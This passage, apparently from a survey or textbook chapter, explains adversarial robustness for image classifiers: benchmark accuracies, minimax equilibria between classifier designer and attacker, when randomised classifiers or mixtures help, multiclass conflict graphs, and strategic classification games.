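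Wasted transport is a doubtful explanation for these gains. Swapping destinations can't save anything if the original images are at least twice as far apart as the longest move. Here that threshold is about 1, and two CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values differ by 0.1 on average are already at least 5.5 apart. The waste the paper measured for simple gradient ascent was tiny, and at the penalty weight used in training it lowers the adversary's objective by only 0.024. Another method in the comparison wasted seven times as much but was slightly more robust. The new adversaries may well be better, but perhaps for another reason, such as sharing information across images.

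### Accuracy on the standard benchmarks

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues didn't aim for record accuracy, and their baselines are weak. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a network of similar size by Rice, Wong and Kolter at about 68% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same limit of 0.5, well above every method in the table. So it isn't clear that the new adversaries would improve a well-tuned training run.

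Extra training data has improved robustness much more than better transport methods have. In 2023, Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and co-authors reached 84.9% robust accuracy at practically the same limit by training large networks on millions of images generated by a diffusion model. Under the other standard test, which allows every pixel value to change by up to 8/255, they reached 70.7%.

Brian Bartoldson and co-authors raised the second figure to about 74% in 2024, again with more computation and artificial data. They predicted that it would level off near 90% with further scaling. From a small test, they estimated that people would reach a similar limit, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. If so, part of the remaining error comes from an ambiguity set that is too large rather than from a bad classifier.

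### When the attacker leaves the set

All of these figures assume that the attacker stays within the limit. The two standard limits on CIFAR-10 allow quite different attacks. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 moves an image by a Euclidean distance of 1.74, more than three times the limit of 0.5. An attacker with a Euclidean limit of 0.5 can change a single number by 0.5, which is 16 times the change that the per-pixel limit allows. A slight rotation can break both limits, although a person would hardly notice it.

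Sinha and colleagues make a similar point about large perturbations. Small changes to every pixel can eventually make an image unrecognisable to people, while an attack on one critical region can leave the rest untouched. A network trained against the first kind of attack is not guaranteed to resist the second.

Natural shifts often fall outside the set as well. On CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, ordinary training was more accurate than every robust method that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested. Madry's method lost nearly 7 points on the first collection and more than 6 on the second. On corrupted images, ordinary training was the most accurate at the mildest level, with 91.5% against 89.2% for the convex-network method. At the most severe level, it fell to 68.4%, while the convex-network method scored 74.0%. A designer who mainly expects new photographs of the same kinds of objects would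 do better with ordinary training.

The obvious response is to enlarge the set to include every attack the designer can think of. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh tried this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). They proved that in a simple statistical model, increasing robustness to one kind of perturbation necessarily reduces robustness to another. In their experiments, networks trained against several kinds at once were less robust to each kind than networks trained against that kind alone.

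## Does the game have an equilibrium, and should the classifier randomise?

The designer moves first by deploying a classifier, and the attacker moves second after studying it. When the game has an equilibrium, moving first does not disadvantage the designer, and the robust classifier is also optimal for the adversary's least favourable distribution. If the value of the game depends on who moves first, this no longer holds. For any distribution the adversary chooses, some classifier then does better on it than the robust classifier does in its worst case.

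### An example with three inputs

Meunier and colleagues illustrate the problem with a data set in which half the examples are negative, all at 0, and half are positive, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move each input by at most 1. The designer has two classifiers: f₁ predicts positive below −½, and f₂ predicts positive above ½.

Without an attack, each classifier misses one group of positives, so its error is 25%. Against f₁, the attacker moves the negatives from 0 to −1 and the positives from −1 to 0. It leaves the positives at 1, which f₁ already gets wrong. Every prediction is now wrong, so the adversarial risk is 1. By symmetry, f₂ also has an adversarial risk of 1.

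Now suppose the designer tosses a coin for each input to decide which classifier to use. The attacker can still move all the positives to 0, where both classifiers predict negative. But a negative can be moved either to −1, which fools only f₁, or to 1, which fools only f₂, so half of the attacks on negatives fail. The adversarial risk is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

In equilibrium the attacker has to randomise too. If all the negatives went to 1, the designer would stop randomising and always use f₁, for a risk of ½. If half go each way, each classifier has a risk of ¾, and neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

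The designer can do as well without the coin toss by using a third classifier, which always predicts positive. It gets every positive right and every negative wrong whatever the attacker does, so its risk is ½. No classifier of any kind can do better, because the attacker can move all the positives to 0, where nothing distinguishes the two classes. The value of the game over all classifiers is therefore ½, and a deterministic linear rule achieves it, since predicting positive above −10 has the same effect as always predicting positive.

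This larger game has an equilibrium, but its least favourable distribution doesn't help in training. With every input at 0, every classifier, including f₁ and f₂, has an error of ½. The robust classifier is always among the best on a least favourable distribution, but it may tie with fragile ones.

### A theorem for mixtures of classifiers

Meunier and colleagues proved that the two orders of play have the same value for any family of classifiers, provided the designer may mix them. Let μ be a probability distribution over the classifier's parameters θ, and let 𝒜 be the set of distributions that the adversary can reach by moving each input at most ε. Then

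$$\inf_{\mu}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu,\ (x,y) \sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta, (x, y))\right] = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{A}}\ \inf_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu,\ (x,y) \sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta, (x, y))\right]$$

The loss has to be measurable, nonnegative and bounded, and its value at an example can't be lower than the values it approaches nearby. As in their DRO result, the 0-1 loss meets these conditions for networks with continuous activations. The theorem doesn't require a convex loss, so it covers deep networks. The theorem holds because the expected loss is linear in both μ and Q, and the adversary's set is convex and compact.

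A worst distribution always exists, but there may be no best mixture, in which case the designer can only get arbitrarily close to the game's value and the equilibrium is approximate. An exact equilibrium exists if the family is finite, or if the parameters form a compact set and the loss satisfies a further continuity condition.

A designer who moves second never needs to randomise, because once the distribution is known, some single classifier is as good as any mixture (or nearly as good, if no best one exists). The right-hand side is therefore the same with or without mixing, so any difference between the best single classifier's adversarial risk and the value of the game is due to not randomising. That difference is 25 percentage points with only f₁ and f₂, and zero if constant classifiers are allowed. The theorem doesn't show when the difference is positive.

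Meunier and colleagues search for the best mixture of L given classifiers by alternating between attacking the current mixture and shifting weight away from the classifiers that do badly. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the attacks are exact, the best mixture found in T rounds is within 2√(L/T) of the optimum. For ten classifiers and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.06. Finding exact attacks is usually NP-hard, so they also developed a version that replaces the maximum with a smoothed average over randomly sampled attacks.

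They tested the algorithms on 1,000 points from three Gaussian clusters, with the negatives centred at (0, 0) and the positives at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The designer could mix ten linear classifiers, each with a training error below 40%. The best mixture beat the best single classifier whenever the attacker could move points by more than 2. However, the clusters are so close that an attacker who can move points by at least 1.5 can give both classes the same distribution. Always predicting one class is then optimal among all classifiers, but the 40% limit excluded that option.

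On CIFAR-10, they trained mixtures of up to four networks, attacking the current mixture at each step with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value. Under a strong attack adapted to mixtures, the mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by more than one percentage point, without losing clean accuracy. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four networks took twelve times as long. They kept the better of two runs for each setup and acknowledge that precise conclusions are difficult. A single network trained with twelve times the computation would be a useful comparison.

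### Equilibria without randomised classifiers

For two classes, the designer doesn't need to randomise if they can choose any decision region. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that the game with the 0-1 loss then has an equilibrium in which the designer uses one deterministic classifier. The result holds in Euclidean space and in more general spaces where any two points have a midpoint. Midpoints matter because the adversary can move a positive and a negative example that are at most 2ε apart to their midpoint, where every classifier gets one of them wrong.

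This also lets us calculate the value. If the classes are equally common, it is half the largest share of the positives that the adversary can pair with negatives at most 2ε away. In the three-input example with a limit of 1, every positive is close enough to a negative, so the value is ½. With a limit of 0.4, the adversary can't move any positive and negative to the same point, so the value is zero. A classifier that predicts positive outside ±½ achieves this. At that limit, f₁, f₂ and all their mixtures have a risk of ¼, so choosing a better boundary helps more than randomising between f₁ and f₂.

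Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, extended the result to surrogate losses, which are closer to what designers train on. Their theorem covers any loss that meets a mild continuity condition, never rises as the margin grows, and falls to zero for large margins, including the hinge, logistic and exponential losses. It does not require both classes to have densities, an assumption they attribute to Pydi and Jog's theorem. The designer may choose any score function, again without randomising.

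They also give an exact test for optimality. A score function f\* and an adversary's distribution Q\* are both optimal precisely when

- Q\* is a best response to f\*, and
- f\* minimises the ordinary surrogate risk under Q\*, at almost every input.

Every optimal attack is therefore a best response to every optimal classifier. Some optimal attacks don't depend on which surrogate loss the designer uses.

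Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this explains *transfer attacks*, in which adversarial examples made for one network also fool another. If both networks are nearly optimal, the same attack should work on both, so adversarial examples would be a property of the data and not of a particular network. This can be only part of the explanation, because adversarial examples also transfer between ordinary networks, which are not trained for robustness and are far from optimal. The theorem doesn't show how to compute the attacks, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

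In practice, they suggest updating the classifier and the attack distribution together. Adversarial training instead recomputes the attack from scratch for each new version of the network, which takes a lot of computation.

### When mixing helps

These results seem to conflict with earlier work. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that their version of the game has no equilibrium when both players are deterministic, and that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Pinot and colleagues showed that randomising helps against an adversary whose objective includes a penalty, while the equilibria without randomising require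 that the classifier can be chosen from a very large set.

For two classes, a short argument shows why a large enough set makes randomising unnecessary. Let p(x) be the probability that a randomised classifier predicts positive at x. Replace it with a deterministic one that predicts positive wherever p(x) is above a threshold t. An attacker can fool this new classifier on a positive input if the lowest value of p within reach is at most t. If t is uniform between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 1 minus that lowest value, which is exactly the chance that the attacker fools the randomised classifier. The same holds for negative inputs with the highest value of p. So

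$$R_\varepsilon(\text{randomised}) = \int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(\text{threshold } t)\, dt$$

An average can't be lower than all of its terms, so at least one threshold gives a risk no higher than the randomised classifier's. In the three-input example, the coin toss has p = ½ outside ±½ and p = 0 between them. Thresholds below ½ give a classifier with risk 1, and the others give one that always predicts negative, with risk ½. The average is ¾, which is the risk of the coin toss.

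For a mixture of networks, the threshold classifier is a weighted vote. A designer with enough compute to run every network on every input should therefore use a vote with the right threshold instead of picking one network at random. Picking at random takes less compute, because only one network has to run. The theorem guarantees only that some threshold does at least as well as the mixture, so a simple majority vote may do worse.

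If votes are too expensive or the designer must use a restricted family, mixing can help. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact formula for the gain. At each example, take the share of the mixture that the attacker could fool with a separate perturbation for each classifier, and subtract the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. They call the difference the *matching penny gap*, after a game in which one player tries to match the other's choice of heads or tails. Then

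$$R_\varepsilon(\text{mixture}) = \text{average } R_\varepsilon \text{ of its members} - \text{average matching penny gap}$$

In the coin-toss example, the members' average risk is 1. The gap is ½ at the negatives, where each classifier can be fooled but no single perturbation fools both, and 0 at the positives. The average gap is therefore ¼, and the mixture's risk is 1 − ¼ = ¾. A mixture beats the best single classifier in the family only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and that classifier's risk. Mixing a strong network with a weak one can therefore give a higher risk than using the strong one alone, even when the two fail in different ways.

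They also give an example where mixing beats every linear classifier, including those that always predict one class. It has one positive input with half the probability mass and three negative inputs with a sixth each. The best linear classifier has an adversarial risk of 1/3, while an even mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4.

### More than two classes

The threshold argument fails with three or more classes, because a single number p(x) no longer describes the prediction. Suppose three equally common inputs belong to three different classes, and the attacker can move any two of them to the same point, but not all three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one input, since protecting two would require two different predictions at their shared point. Its lowest possible adversarial risk is therefore 2/3. A randomised classifier can reduce the risk to ½ by giving each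 class a probability of ½ wherever two of them can meet.

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) turns such problems into graphs, in which two examples conflict if they have different labels and are at most 2ε apart. The best deterministic classifier protects the conflict-free set of examples with the largest total weight, and finding that set is a hard combinatorial problem in general. A randomised classifier can protect each example with some probability, as long as the probabilities add up to at most 1 across any conflicting examples that can all be perturbed to the same point. Finding the best one means solving a linear program.

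In a ring of five equally common inputs, all from different classes and each in conflict with its two neighbours, a deterministic classifier can protect at most two. Its risk is therefore 3/5, compared with 1/2 for the best randomised classifier. The gain from randomising can be much larger. With 20 equidistant inputs from 20 classes, spaced so that an adversary can move any two but no three to the same point, a deterministic classifier can protect only one input, while a randomised one can protect each with probability 1/2. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the difference in risk can approach 1/2.

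They also show that randomising helps only if the graph has one of three features: a ring of at least four examples in which only neighbours conflict, such a ring with conflicts and non-conflicts swapped, or a group in which any two examples can be altered to give the same input but the whole group can't. The last is impossible under the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, because the inputs within reach of an image then form a box, and boxes that all overlap in pairs share a common point.

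Real images may have none of these features. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and co-authors found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value. At a limit of 8/255, two images conflict only if no value differs by more than 0.063. The training set therefore has no conflicts, so some deterministic classifier has zero adversarial risk on it. Any gain from randomising on these images must come from the limitations of networks and training methods, not from the game.

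### Does randomising work in practice?

In the first experiments, Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack adapted to their randomised classifier, against 42% for adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) later reported in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that existing randomised ensembles are more vulnerable than their inventors claimed. A mixture is hard to attack well, so a weak attack can easily make it look robust. Meunier and colleagues' gain of more than one point is a more believable estimate of the benefit, although it comes from only two runs per setup.

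Even if the random choice stays secret, an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability ½, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds 97% of the time. Adversarial risk measures the average rate of success, which is the right measure of the threat from a spammer who sends millions of emails, but not from a burglar who needs to fool a face-recognition lock only once.

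Some uses also require the classifier to give the same answer every time it sees the same input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to make certain randomised classifiers deterministic by drawing the random noise in advance and reusing it for every input. With enough draws, the fixed classifier's adversarial loss is likely to be close to the original's, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of perturbations available to the attacker. Drawing the noise in advance can also help in training, because the designer can fit the classifier to those exact draws.

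### Equilibria in transport-based DRO

If the loss is convex in the parameters, the designer can replace a random choice between two parameter vectors with their average, whose expected loss is no higher under any distribution. Linear classifiers therefore don't need randomising with the hinge loss, but may with the 0-1 loss.

Shafiee and colleagues use this in their conditions for an equilibrium when the adversary has a transport budget. The permitted parameters must form a convex set, and the loss must be convex in them. The remaining conditions ensure that both players have a best strategy:

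- The transport cost must grow at least as fast as some power p of the distance moved.
- The loss must grow more slowly than that power as the example moves away.
- Under at least one distribution in the set, extreme parameters must have a high expected loss, so that the best parameters don't run off to infinity.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The hinge loss with a 1-Wasserstein ball and unbounded inputs violates the second condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a least favourable distribution, although one may still exist. The two orders of play can have the same value whether or not it does. Restricting the inputs to a fixed range or measuring transport by squared distance restores the guarantee.

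Finding a least favourable distribution is harder than finding a best response. Against a fixed classifier, the adversary's objective is linear in the distribution. An adversary who moves first must maximise the lowest loss that any classifier could achieve. This objective is concave in the distribution, but evaluating it requires minimising over all classifiers. Shafiee and colleagues show that this problem also reduces to a finite convex program, under essentially the same conditions that make ordinary transport-based DRO tractable, including that the loss is the maximum of finitely many suitable functions.

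The program optimises how to divide each training example's mass among these functions and how far to move each part. The hinge loss is the maximum of two functions, 0 and 1 − m, so each example splits into at most two points. A sample of 1,000 examples therefore gives a least favourable distribution with at most 2,000 points. Solving one convex program for the classifier and another for the distribution gives an equilibrium.

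### Images that can fool a person

In an image classification task, Shafiee and colleagues computed both a best response to the robust classifier and an equilibrium strategy for the adversary. The images from the best response could deceive only an algorithm, while those from the equilibrium strategy could also deceive a person.

The three-input example suggests why. The attacker's best response to f₁ puts the negatives at −1 and the positives at 0 and 1. This makes f₁ wrong every time, but only because its threshold is in the wrong place. A classifier that predicts positive above −½ would get all of these examples right. In the game over all classifiers, the attacker's equilibrium strategy puts everything at 0, where no classifier could tell the labels apart.

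A best response generally needs to exploit only one classifier's weaknesses, whereas a least favourable distribution has to be hard for every classifier the designer could have chosen. It therefore has to remove or imitate the features that really distinguish the classes. Shafiee and colleagues point out that examples drawn from such a distribution should therefore transfer between models, and that including them in training may make a model more robust. Transfer is guaranteed only within the family of classifiers used to compute the examples, and the requirement of a convex loss excludes deep networks.

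### Back to the 2002 classifier

The minimax probability machine's worst-case distributions are also a best response but not part of an equilibrium. In the example with means 0 and 6, the adversary puts 20% of each class on the threshold at 2, with the rest of the lower class at −0.5 and the rest of the upper class at 7. A designer who saw these distributions could move the threshold slightly above 2, leaving errors only in the upper class and cutting the average error from 20% to 10% if the classes are equally common. The adversary would then choose new distributions, and the two sides would keep adjusting without reaching an equilibrium.

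Randomising near the threshold fixes this. Suppose the classifier predicts the upper class with probability

$$p(x) = \frac{(x + 0.5)^2}{18.75} \quad \text{for } x \text{ between } -0.5 \text{ and } 3.83$$

and never below that range and always above it. This probability is at most a third of the quadratic ((x + 0.5)/2.5)², whose average over the lower class is 20% for every distribution with the right mean and variance. The lower class's error therefore can't exceed 6.7%. The probability of predicting the lower class, 1 − p(x), is at most two-thirds of ((7 − x)/5)², whose average over the upper class is also 20%, so the upper class's error can't exceed 13.3%.

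The average of the two limits is 10%, the lowest error any classifier can achieve on the adversary's original distributions. The randomised rule and those distributions therefore form an equilibrium for the average error. The distributions are least favourable, but only in a game where the designer may randomise. The randomised rule also does better on the machine's own criterion, the larger of the two class errors, with 13.3% compared with 20% for the best single threshold.

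The randomised rule has the better guarantee, but if both classes are Gaussian, it misclassifies more than 5% of each class, compared with 2.3% for the threshold at 2. A designer who thinks the classes are probably close to Gaussian would do better to keep the threshold.

### Attackers with their own aims

So far the attacker has wanted the classifier to be wrong. Real attackers usually want something else, such as delivering an advertisement or getting a loan. If their moves stay within the ambiguity set, the minimax bound still holds, because they can't do more damage than an adversary who seeks only damage. But the bound may be very pessimistic, and the best classifier against them may be quite different from the minimax one.

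In a variant of the three-input example, each input is an applicant who wants a positive prediction and will move by up to 1 to get it. The designer can announce that only applicants at least 1.5 from 0 will pass. The qualified applicants, at −1 and 1, move by 0.5 and pass, while the unqualified ones, at 0, can get no further than ±1. The classifier makes no errors, though every qualified applicant has to spend effort on moving. Against an attacker who simply wanted errors, no classifier could get its error rate below 50%.

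Announcing the rule is essential here, because qualified applicants who didn't know about it wouldn't adjust to it and would fail. Moving first is therefore an advantage in this game, though it never is in a zero-sum game. Researchers call the problem *strategic classification*, and models in which the designer commits first are Stackelberg games.

Randomising can help in these games for much the same reason as before. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) has a similar example, with a cluster of negatives between two clusters of positives. The best single threshold has a risk of 0.61, because all the negatives can get past it. If the designer picks one of two thresholds at random, the negatives have to choose which one to aim for, and some of them fail. As in the earlier examples, how much randomising seems to help depends on what it is compared with, since the classes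 are equally common and rejecting everyone would have a risk of only 0.5.

Randomising can help much more when the designer learns from mistakes over many rounds. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) considers a central position connected to Δ outer ones, where people can move along any connection. Only one outer position really qualifies, and the learner doesn't know which. An adversary can force any deterministic learner into at least Δ − 1 mistakes, because each mistake may rule out only one position. A randomised learner can keep the expected number to at most log Δ. With 1,000 outer positions, these bounds are 999 and about 10.

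That advantage depends on how the positions are connected. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) constructs networks of positions on which every randomised learner makes an expected number of mistakes at least on the order of min(√(Td), dΔ). Here T is the number of rounds, d measures the complexity of the possible rules, and Δ is the largest number of connections from any position. Over enough rounds, the expected number of mistakes on these networks grows at least in proportion to Δ, not just its logarithm.
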